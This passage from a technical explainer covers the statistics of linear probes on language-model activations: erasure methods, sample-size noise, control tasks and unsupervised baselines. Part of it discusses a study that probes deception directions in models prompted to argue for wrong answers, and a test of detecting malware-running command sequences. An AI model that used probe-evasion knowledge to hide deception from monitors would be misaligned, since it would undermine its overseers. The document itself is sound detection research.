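Fitting on standardised activations, as Jiang did, makes the probe's direction an even less reliable target. Converting the weights back to the original units means dividing each by its component's standard deviation, so components that barely vary can get the largest weights. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction therefore barely changed the activations, so it's not surprising that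 it barely affected the model.

The results from the bracket-tracking transformer could lead to the opposite mistake. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's task accuracy by close to a third, while the refitted probe lost no accuracy. The deletion disrupted something the model relied on, but the bracket depth was still linearly readable. A drop in task accuracy therefore doesn't show that the information was gone, and Jiang recommends refitting the probe before interpreting any such result.

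### What a count of removals measures

Deleting one direction can leave a property readable, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the deletion. It fits a linear classifier, deletes the classifier's direction, fits another classifier to what remains, and continues until the classifiers do no better than chance. Some researchers treat the number of rounds as the number of directions that represent the property.

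*Caught in the Act* (Anonymous, 2025) applied this to deception. The researchers asked Qwen models, and versions of them trained by DeepSeek, to argue for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, then fitted logistic regression to the final token's activation. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and after nearly 100 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. The paper concludes that there are "multitudes of linear directions that encode deception".

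The number of rounds is not a count of features. Deception is a yes-or-no label here, so deleting the difference in means would bring every optimally fitted logistic probe to chance on the fitting data in one step. INLP takes longer because it deletes the classifiers' directions instead. If a classifier's direction has a cosine of c with the current difference in means, deleting it multiplies the length of that difference by √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.2, each round shortens the difference by only about 2%, and halving it takes 34 rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on the angle between the classifiers' directions and the difference in means, which depends on the scatter of the activations and on how the researcher fits the classifiers.

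Parity is a good test because it is a single bit. Jiang ran INLP on five architectures that had learned parity, and the average number of rounds ranged from 66 to 100, in activations with only 128 components. Some models reached the 100-round limit with the label still readable. With 768 components and a limit of 256 rounds, INLP reduced readability to chance in only 4 of 16 models, across parity and bracket depth. Jiang attributes this to wider activations storing the same information more redundantly. The larger models in *Caught in the Act* also have wider activations, so their higher counts may reflect width rather than how many kinds of deception they represent.

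*LEACE* reports an experiment in which INLP removed far more dimensions than needed. The goal was to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT. The means of 18 classes can differ in at most 17 independent directions, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

One successful deletion also doesn't show that there is only one feature. Suppose honest answers have the activation (0, 0), lies have (2, 0), and misleading omissions have (0, 2). If half of the deceptive answers are lies, the difference in means between deceptive and honest answers is (1, 1). Deleting that direction moves lies to (1, −1) and omissions to (−1, 1), while honest answers stay at (0, 0). The means are now equal, although there were two features from the start, and a linear readout can still tell lies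 from omissions. Deception itself also remains perfectly detectable, because honest answers are at the origin and all deceptive answers are the same distance away from it, but a weighted sum can't compute that distance.

### Information that a weighted sum cannot extract

Unequal spread is probably the simplest way that classes with equal means can still be told apart. For the two Gaussian classes from before, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, every linear readout has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance from the mean has an AUROC of about 0.80.

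In the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, an example is positive when the signs of its two components differ. Suppose the positives are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the negatives are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both class means are then (0, 0), and every linear readout has an AUROC of 0.5. The product of the two components separates the classes perfectly, because it is −1 for every positive and +1 for every negative.

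Nonlinear classifiers may recover a concept after a linear erasure, so He et al. tested their edited activations with small neural networks as well as linear probes. *LEACE* does not claim to stop nonlinear classifiers. Earlier erasure methods targeted particular families of them but did not protect well against other families. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block nonlinear classifiers in general while preserving the other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and even finding it might be infeasible.

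A model's own later computation is nonlinear too, so it may use what a linear probe cannot find. The transformer that Saurez and colleagues trained on modular division did this by design. One of Jiang's Mamba models may have done it without being designed to. After 23 rounds of INLP, a new probe read parity with 0.514 accuracy (chance is 0.5), but deleting all 23 directions inside the running model did not reduce its accuracy on the task. This was a single training run, and the other parity models for which INLP got close to chance generally did lose accuracy, so the result only suggests that this can happen.

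Ordinary information theory does not distinguish information that is easy to extract from information that is hard to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues addressed this by fixing a family of predictors V, such as all linear ones. *LEACE* restates their definition. Let H_V(Y | h) be the lowest expected logistic loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the activation, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest that it can reach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

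I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Under linear guardedness, usable information is zero when V consists of the linear predictors. In the XOR example, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the activation completely determines the label, so ordinary mutual information is 1 bit, while linear usable information is 0 bits. Usable information rises to 1 bit if V also includes readouts that use products of components.

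The outlier example also has 0 bits of linear usable information, even though a threshold on the activation is 95% accurate. Usable information is defined using logistic loss, so it is also sensitive to large errors.

Usable information can also grow from one layer to the next, as it did for Alain and Bengio's probes. If a layer computes the product of the two XOR components and stores it as a third, linear usable information goes from 0 bits to 1. So the failure of even the best linear probe at one layer doesn't rule out success at the next. Adding predictors to a family also never reduces usable information. As with linear probes, the score of a particular nonlinear classifier is only a lower bound on the usable information for its family.

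### How much room linear access needs

When a model stores a property as an XOR or as unequal spread, linear readouts miss it because the form is nonlinear. But even when a model stores every feature as a direction and adds the directions together, nonlinear methods can recover features that linear readouts cannot.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two requirements. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of which are active in any one text. Feature i has the value zᵢ and the direction aᵢ, and the activation is the sum

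h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

They call this linear representation. Linear accessibility also requires every feature i to have a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ on every text with at most k active features. This is difficult because the readout bᵢ·h includes a term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) from every other active feature j, and these interference terms can add up.

The number of activation components needed, d, depends on which kind of access is required.

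| Kind of access | Number of components |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | On the order of k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear | At least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, and k² log m is enough |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal with few active parts from a small number of measurements. The decoder searches the combinations of features that would produce the observed activation for the one with the smallest total absolute value, so it does not compute a weighted sum.

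For linear access, the sufficient number of dimensions d comes from choosing the directions at random and using each one as its own probe vector. To keep the total error below ε when k features are active, any two directions must have a dot product smaller than ε/k. Random directions achieve this if d is on the order of log m divided by (ε/k)², which is where the k² comes from.

Proving how many dimensions are necessary takes more work, because probe vectors need not match the feature directions. Garg and colleagues put all the products bᵢ·aⱼ into an m × m matrix. The entries on its diagonal must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. By a known theorem, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. By a result from graph theory, some feature must then have at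 least 2k others interfering with its probe. At least k of those shift the probe's output in the same direction, so the readout fails on a text in which they are all active.

The formulas leave out constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate how many features a model with 5,120 components can hold, but we can use them to see how the requirements grow. With a million possible features, going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the nonlinear formula by about 8 and the linear lower bound by about 40. The same lower bound applies when features are either present or absent and the readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, as long as k is below √m. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help, because they don't change the ranking of scores.

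These are worst-case results about all the features together. If d is below the lower bound, at least one feature's readout must fail on at least one permitted combination, but the theorem doesn't determine which. A model could still have a perfect linear readout for harmfulness while less important features interfere with one another. The failing combination might also never occur in real text, in which case the failure wouldn't affect the AUROC on a realistic population.

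Garg and colleagues also construct a set of features in which each probe vector bᵢ is nearly at right angles to its own feature's direction aᵢ, while all the feature directions nearly coincide. The features are still linearly accessible, with d growing at the same rate as before. If the features occur independently of one another, the difference in means for a feature recovers aᵢ, because the other features average out. But in this construction, a readout along aᵢ responds to every active feature. When the cosine between directions is about 0.9, the intended feature adds about 10 to the score when active, and each other active feature adds about 9. The difference in means would therefore mostly count how many features are active, whereas bᵢ would read the intended one almost without error.

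The construction needs long vectors. If all the feature directions and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readout error is small, each probe must nearly align with its own feature, and different features must be nearly at right angles. The bounds don't settle whether language models are closer to this arrangement or to the construction, which is an empirical question.

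## How sample size and fitting change the estimate

The formulas so far treat the class means and the scatter as known, but researchers have to estimate them, often from a few hundred labelled examples. A readout's score on the examples used to fit it is usually too high. Its score on held-out examples is a fair measure of that readout, but it can be far below the linear optimum if the readout was badly estimated.

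### Separating random labels

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a linear readout can separate. Suppose N points in d dimensions are in general position, with no accidental alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. A linear readout has k = d + 1 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. Let C(N, k) be the number of labellings it can separate.

Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a small nudge can then put the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so

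C(N + 1, k) = C(N, k) + C(N, k − 1)

A single point has two labellings, and both are separable. Adding points one at a time shows that the number of separable labellings of N points is twice the sum of the first k binomial coefficients of N − 1. For the four XOR points in the plane, that is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two are the XOR labelling and its reverse.

The result, as a share of all 2^N labellings, equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. A linear readout can therefore separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points and half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. The share falls steeply near 2(d + 1) points. With 4,096 components, a readout can separate about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points, but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

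Real activations may be harder to separate than this. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to points on lower-dimensional structures. If the data lie on a few flat subspaces, most labellings stop being separable once the number of points passes twice the smallest subspace's dimension, however many components the vectors have. Even so, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that labelled activations in probing studies are often nearly separable. A perfect score on the fitting examples is therefore weak evidence that a property is readable.

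### Noise in the estimated class means

The difference in means is far less flexible than a fitted classifier, but small samples also make it less accurate. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent components, each with variance 1 within both classes, and the true difference in means, Δ, has length 2. Because the variance is the same in every direction, Δ is the best readout, with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), about 0.92. A researcher estimates Δ from n = 100 examples per class.

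Each component of a class average has a sampling variance of 1/n, so each component of the difference between two averages has a variance of 2/n. Write the estimate as Δ̂ = Δ + ε, where ε is the error. Its expected squared length is the sum over all the components:

E|ε|² = 2d/n = 2 × 4,096/100 ≈ 82

So the error has a length of about 9, while the signal has a length of 2. In this many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to Δ, so the squared lengths add up and Δ̂ is about √(4 + 82) ≈ 9.3 long. The class averages differ by Δ·Δ̂ ≈ 4 when scored along Δ̂, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation equal to the length of Δ̂. The separation is then

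d′(Δ̂) ≈ |Δ|² / √(|Δ|² + 2d/n) ≈ 4/9.3 ≈ 0.43

This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. The entire loss comes from the sample, not from the property or the choice of readout.

| Examples per class used for fitting | Expected held-out AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

On the 200 fitting examples, the same direction has an AUROC of almost 1. Each positive example is part of the positive average, which raises its own score by about d/n = 41, and each negative example lowers its own score by the same amount. The average scores of the two classes therefore differ by about 82 even if the true Δ is zero, while the standard deviation of the scores is only about 9.

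This problem is well known in statistics. In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) studied a rule that divides each component of the difference in means by that component's variance. They proved that errors in the estimated class means can make this rule no better than random guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. For the example above, their formula gives an accuracy of about 59%, while the best readout gets 84%. They recommend keeping only the components that differ most clearly between the classes. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows why with an example that has 100 examples and 1,000 components. Components after the first ten add only noise, and by 200 components the noise outweighs the signal. Selecting components helps much less if the class difference is spread thinly over all of them.

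### Effective dimension

Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction. For a general within-class covariance Σ, the separation becomes

d′(Δ̂) ≈ |Δ|² / √(ΔᵀΣΔ + 2 tr(Σ²)/n)

where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions, which are the uncorrelated axes of the scatter. If s² is the variance along Δ, the ratio tr(Σ²)/s⁴ takes the place of d in the earlier formula. We can call this ratio the effective dimension.

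For example, suppose 50 of the 4,096 directions have variance 1, the rest have variance 0.01, and Δ lies in the span of those 50. The effective dimension is then about 50. With the same 100 examples per class and the same Δ of length 2, the expected AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.90.

But the effective dimension can also be much larger than d. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. At the layer they used, the direction of greatest variance had about 6,700 times the variance of one probe's direction. If Δ lay along a direction with variance that low, the effective dimension would be at least 6,700², or about 45 million. A difference in means from 100 examples per class would then score about 0.50 when the optimum was 0.92, because a small error along the direction of greatest variance would dominate the probe's output. Removing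 that direction before fitting would eliminate this source of noise.

Researchers can check for sampling noise with Henry's split-half cosine, which compares the estimates of Δ from two halves of the examples. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives its expected value as 1/(1 + 4d/(nρ²)), where ρ is the distance between the class means in units of a component's standard deviation. On harmful and harmless requests in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this formula matched the measured cosines to within 0.0008 at every depth. For the worked example, the formula gives 0.024, because the squared error in each half is about 41 times the squared signal. Henry's average of 0.970 implies that the squared error in each half was about 3% of the squared signal.

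Results are not always this good. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured split-half cosines in a model called E2B. With last-token activations, the cosine for the difference in means averaged 0.858 in English but only 0.105 in Yoruba. The weights of a logistic probe were less stable in both languages, at 0.516 and −0.016. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) compared language directions from 100 sentences with directions from 1,000. In the worst language, the cosine averaged about 0.96 for the Aya models and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the 1,000 sentences included the first 100. Even when the cosine is high, the remaining error can cause problems if it lies along a direction in which activations vary widely.

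### What a null result excludes

Suppose a researcher tests a fitted direction on 50 held-out examples per class and gets an AUROC of 0.50. If the scores contain no information about the labels, every ordering of the examples is equally likely, and the standard error with m examples per class is

√((2m + 1)/(12m²)) = √(101/30,000) ≈ 0.058

The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. The AUROC compares 2,500 pairs, which would give a standard error of only 0.01 if they were independent, but the pairs share examples and so contain much less information.

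This interval applies to the fitted direction. In the worked example, the fitted direction has a true AUROC of 0.62, so almost half of studies that test it with 50 examples per class would report a null result, even though the best linear readout detects the property with an AUROC of 0.92.

To get a limit on the optimum, we have to run the noise calculation in reverse. An AUROC of 0.61 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.41. With 4,096 equally noisy components and 100 fitting examples per class, a Δ of length 1.95 would produce that d′, and its optimum is also about 0.92. So even if we measure an AUROC of 0.50, we can rule out only optima above roughly 0.92, and this limit depends on the assumed scatter.

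A learning curve, which plots the held-out score against the number of fitting examples, shows whether more data would help. If the curve is still rising at the full sample size, the final score is not an upper bound. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Held-out accuracy closely followed a prediction based on the ratio of examples to components, with a median rank correlation of 0.86.

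For the difference in means, the formula above also allows extrapolation to unlimited data, because 1/d′² is linear in 1/n. In the worked example, 1/d′² is 10.5 with 50 fitting examples per class and 5.4 with 100, and the line reaches 0.25 at that limit, which corresponds to the correct d′ of 2. But the AUROCs behind the first two values are 0.59 and 0.62, and a test set with 50 examples per class is too small to distinguish them, so the extrapolation needs large test sets. It also estimates only the performance of the population difference in means, which may be well below the linear optimum.

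### Choosing the best layer

Most studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best score. If the researcher uses the test examples to choose the layer, the reported score is too high. If none of 32 layers had any signal and their scores were independent, the best score would average about two standard errors above chance. With 50 test examples per class, that is an AUROC of 0.62, the same as the real signal in the worked example. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the actual inflation is smaller, but trying several token positions and pooling methods increases it.

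In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's activations with the output weights from many stages of its training and reported the result for the most accurate set. Because they chose this set after scoring them all, they correctly call the result an upper bound on the accuracy of any single set. The bound applies only to the sets of weights they tried.

The usual solution is to choose the layer on a third portion of the data. Gao and colleagues fitted probes on about 64% of the examples, chose the layer using another 16% (the validation set), and reported accuracy on the remaining 20%. This removes the upward bias, but if the validation set is small, the estimate can be too low because noise may lead the researcher to pick a layer that isn't the best.

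### Where unregularised probes put their weight

Fitted probes face a choice between ignoring the scatter, as the difference in means does, and correcting for a noisy estimate of it. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, controls this choice. For a probe that predicts the target by least squares, Emneby and colleagues derive the weight along each principal direction:

wᵢ = covᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)

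Here covᵢ is the covariance between the activation's position along direction i and the target, σᵢ² is the variance along that direction, n is the total number of examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a yes-or-no label, the covariances are proportional to the components of Δ, so a very large λ gives the difference-in-means direction and λ = 0 gives the LDA direction.

A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σᵢσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the fit divides this covariance by the direction's variance, σᵢ². The resulting weight is about σ_f/(σᵢ√n), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. Each unrelated direction nevertheless adds about the same noise variance to the score, σ_f²/n, because larger weights multiply smaller variations. A probe can therefore point almost entirely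 along unrelated directions and still make useful predictions.

The birth-year experiment shows both errors described at the start of this section. Emneby and colleagues scaled the years so that guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. On an 80/20 split of 8,000 prompts, the unpenalised probe had an error of 0.05 on the fitting data and 0.38 on the held-out data. A penalised probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28.

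We can estimate where the error of the best linear readout lies between these figures. A least-squares fit with 4,097 parameters and 6,400 examples has a lower error on its fitting data than the best linear readout would have on new data. The standard correction, which only works with more examples than components, multiplies the fitting error by 6,400/(6,400 − 4,097) and gives about 0.14. The unpenalised fit to all 8,000 prompts had an error of 0.067, which also corrects to 0.14. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, an error of 0.14 for the best readout predicts a held-out error of about 0.39 for the 6,400-example fit, close to the measured 0.38. So the best linear readout probably makes about half the error of the penalised probe, although neither fitted probe came close to it.

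Emneby and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model uses the directions. They took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without intervention. It fell to 7.1 with the penalised probe and to 6.4 with a direction trained directly on the results of such swaps.

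They chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, which isn't necessarily the best choice for prediction. In their small transformer, trained to predict sequences with three hidden states, the unpenalised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, but changing activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. The unpenalised probe was therefore the better reference for estimating readability. The theory and both experiments cover continuous targets, so they don't directly show what happens with logistic regression.

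For yes-or-no labels, Gao and colleagues show that the penalty alone can change a supervised reference's accuracy by several points. When a linear readout separates the fitting examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because larger weights always reduce the loss. They compared a fixed, weak penalty with one tuned on validation data. With activations from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a hate-speech dataset, accuracy at the chosen layer was 68.3% for logistic regression with the fixed penalty, 70.2% for the difference in means, and 75.9% for logistic regression with the tuned penalty. Averaged over six models and six datasets, tuning the penalty added 3.1 points.

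### Permuted labels and control tasks

A permutation test estimates the scores a procedure would produce if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer, and records the final score. After 999 shuffles, the real score is significant at the 5% level if at most 49 of the shuffled scores equal or exceed it. Repeating the choice of layer for each shuffle accounts for how much that choice inflates the score. If the examples come in matched pairs, the researcher should shuffle labels within pairs so that the data keep their paired structure.

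The test protects against falsely claiming that a property is present. If the real score is similar to the shuffled scores, the property may be absent, or the sample may be too small to reveal it.

Shuffling individual labels also fails to show whether a probe has memorised words. A probe for parts of speech could memorise that "dog" is a noun and get it right in new sentences, without reading anything about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only learn such a control task by recognising words. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

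On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. With a linear probe, the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the second but 5.4 points less selective.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that these control tasks don't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. Selectivity also doesn't measure how well the best linear probe could do. Hewitt and Liang could raise it by using fewer training examples, but a researcher needs more examples to show that a property is absent.

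The same idea works with other kinds of structure, such as an activation's position in a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when copied into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control assigned each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

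### Making a claim of absence credible

Before claiming that a property is not linearly readable, a researcher should first check that the split-half cosine is high, the learning curve has flattened, and the test set is large enough for a narrow confidence interval. With 500 test examples per class, the standard error at chance falls from 0.058 to 0.018. A stable difference in means can still be a poor readout, so the researcher should also try readouts that correct for the scatter, choosing the penalty and layer on validation data.

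None of this shows how strong a signal the procedure would miss. The most direct way to find out is to plant a signal of known strength. The researcher takes real activations from a single class, divides them at random into two groups, and adds the same vector t·u to every activation in one group, where u is a direction of length 1. If the activations have standard deviation s along u, a readout along u has a d′ of t/s, so setting t to 0.95s guarantees that the linear optimum is at least about 0.75. The researcher then runs the full procedure with the two groups as labels, repeats this with new random groups and different directions, and counts how often the procedure finds the signal.

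The procedure's detection limit is the weakest signal it finds in, say, 95% of runs. A null result on the real labels is evidence against signals at or above that limit. In the worked example, the procedure would find a planted signal with an optimal AUROC of 0.92 only about half the time, so a null result would be very weak evidence against a signal of that strength. With 1,000 examples per class for fitting and 500 for testing, the same signal would give an average AUROC of 0.79, about 16 standard errors above chance.

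The choice of u affects the limit because some directions are much noisier than others. Directions from properties the model is known to represent are probably more realistic than random ones. The planted vector is the same for every positive example, but a real property such as deception may take several forms, each shifting the activations in its own direction. If so, the researcher needs to plant a mixture of vectors to test whether the procedure would detect it.

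## Supervised probes as ceilings for methods without labels

A method that looks for a direction without labels can fail because the activations contain little linear signal, or because the method missed a signal that is there. Training a probe with labels on the same activations helps distinguish these cases. If the probe gets an AUROC of 0.95, the method without labels must have missed the signal. If the probe gets 0.55, both explanations remain possible, because the probe may have missed the signal too.

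### The recovered share

To make the comparison, a researcher fixes the extraction protocol and the test set, fits the reference on labelled training examples, runs the other method without labels, and scores both on the test set. The recovered share is then

share = (method − chance) / (reference − chance)

Subtracting chance accuracy makes a large difference to the recovered share. In the tests by Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS) reached 71.2% accuracy and its labelled ceiling was 83.7%. The ratio is 85%, but it falls to 63% after subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both.

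A method's share of the ceiling depends on the reference probe as much as on the method. Measured above the chance level of 0.50, an AUROC of 0.70 is 50% of a 0.90 ceiling and 67% of a 0.80 ceiling, so a researcher can raise the share by fitting a worse reference. Apart from sampling error, a linear reference cannot outperform the best possible linear probe, so a method's share of that optimum is at most its share of the reference.

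The fraction recovered also depends on the metric. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance in both classes, AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.90 correspond to catching about 5.7% and 30% of positives at a 1% false positive rate. The method that recovered 50% of the supervised probe's gain over chance by AUROC recovers only 16% by this measure.

### Three challenges for methods without labels

Methods without labels are most useful for tasks that people cannot judge, but researchers mostly test them on tidy benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with three complications that real tasks are likely to have: features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions without a definite answer.

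Their probes work on pairs of prompts, one ending in a positive answer and one in a negative answer. They take the activation at the last token of each prompt and subtract the average for that answer, so that the answer word itself does not dominate. A probe's score is the difference between the two activations along its direction. The main ways of choosing the direction were:

- CCS, fitted to the pairs without labels.
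- Principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.
- An easy-to-hard probe, fitted with labels on an easier task (statements about which of two numbers is larger) and then applied to the hard one.
- The supervised probe, or ceiling, fitted with labels from the hard task's own training set.

A random direction served as a baseline. The researchers also tested prompting methods, whose ceiling was a prompt containing correctly labelled examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the first challenge, the 70B version for the third, and both models for part of the second.

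For the first challenge, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

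Two other datasets had competing features from the start. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, every method without task labels, except ensembles of PCA directions, gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. For Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit. Except for a prompting method that repeatedly relabels its own examples, the methods matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better.

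The second challenge varied the balance of the training set. On sequences of ten bash commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, only one method without task labels exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. This was the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use that training set and reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 there with balanced data.

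For the third challenge, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no correct answer. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this as the part of the combined variance that comes from within the mathematics scores, which they call relative confidence:

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

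G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. The measure is 1 if correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1 and all political claims 0. It is 0.5 if both sets have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no method without task labels reached 0.6 on this measure. If the two averages were equal, a result below 0.6 would mean that the standard deviation of the political scores was at least 82% of that of the mathematics scores. The supervised probe separated the two kinds of claim well, but its training labels gave the political claims a target of 0.5, an advantage that no real user would have.

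Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many directions and supplementing CCS with labels from the easy task. Both approaches helped in some cases, but not reliably.

Two choices in these experiments affect how far below the ceiling the methods appear to be. The researchers used the layer where CCS did best on the original GSM8K data. A supervised probe might have done better at another layer, so the comparison probably understates how much labels help. They also chose the sign of each unsupervised direction by its AUROC, which requires labels and means that even a random direction scores at least 0.5. The random probe's score is therefore a better value for "chance" than 0.5 when calculating the recovered share.

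### Why the most prominent feature wins

A simple model shows how a method can miss a property that a supervised probe reads easily. With p₊ and p₋ again the shares of positives and negatives, the total covariance that PCA uses is

Σ + p₊p₋ΔΔᵀ

With balanced classes, the property adds |Δ|²/4 to the variance along its own direction. Suppose a second yes-or-no feature, such as a professor's endorsement, is also balanced, unrelated to truth, and shifts activations by a distance |S| at right angles to Δ. It adds |S|²/4 to the variance along its direction. If all other variation is the same in every direction, the first principal component is the direction of the larger shift.

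Suppose the remaining variance is 1, Δ has length 2, and S has length 1.8. With unlimited data, PCA and the supervised difference in means find the same direction, which has an AUROC of 0.92 for truth. If the length of S rises to 2.2, PCA switches to the other feature and its AUROC drops to 0.50, while the supervised reference stays at 0.92. The recovered share falls from 100% to 0%, although truth is as readable as before.

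The same formula may explain why imbalance hurts. With 99% of examples in one class, p₊p₋ is about 0.01 instead of 0.25, so the property adds 25 times less variance and many other features can vary more. But this can't be the whole explanation. CCS and PCA did worse when every GSM8K solution in the training set was correct, but when every solution was incorrect they did as well as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

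In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a first principal component with a difference in means as directions for reading whether a Wikipedia passage was likely to have been in the model's pretraining data. They ran each model with and without the passage as context and recorded how the last token's activation changed at each layer. They projected this change onto one direction per layer and gave the resulting scores to a logistic regression.

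| Model | AUROC, first principal component | AUROC, difference in means | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.981 | 95% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.825 | 0.969 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.947 | 0.974 | 94% |

In Mistral, the fifth principal component's AUROC was 0.138 higher than the first's, so PCA found a good direction but didn't rank it first. Someone without labels would not know to choose the fifth.

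The comparison has two weaknesses. The logistic regression that combines the layers uses labels in both columns, so the table compares ways of choosing directions and not complete methods. Yu and colleagues also computed the directions from 100 of the 250 examples they later scored, which favours the supervised direction because the principal component is computed without labels. This overlap alone could explain the gaps of 0.024 and 0.027 for Llama and Qwen. The gap for Mistral is harder to explain this way, though it is probably inflated too.

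### Supervised references for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. It is trained to approximately reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Nobody knows the model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether the dictionary is any good. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) proposed using labels to build a second dictionary as a standard for judging the first.

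Their test case was how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. They described each prompt by three attributes: the giver's name, the recipient's name, and which of the two comes first. The dictionary entry for attribute a having value v is a conditional mean minus the overall mean:

u(a = v) = (average activation of prompts with a = v) − (average activation of all prompts)

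For an attribute with two values, the entries are p₋Δ and −p₊Δ, so this method extends the difference in means to attributes with many values. It works here because the attributes are independent. If they were correlated, the entry for one would include part of another's effect, so Makelov and colleagues generally recommend a least-squares fit of activations to attributes. *SAGE* (2024), a later method for evaluating SAEs, uses such a fit.

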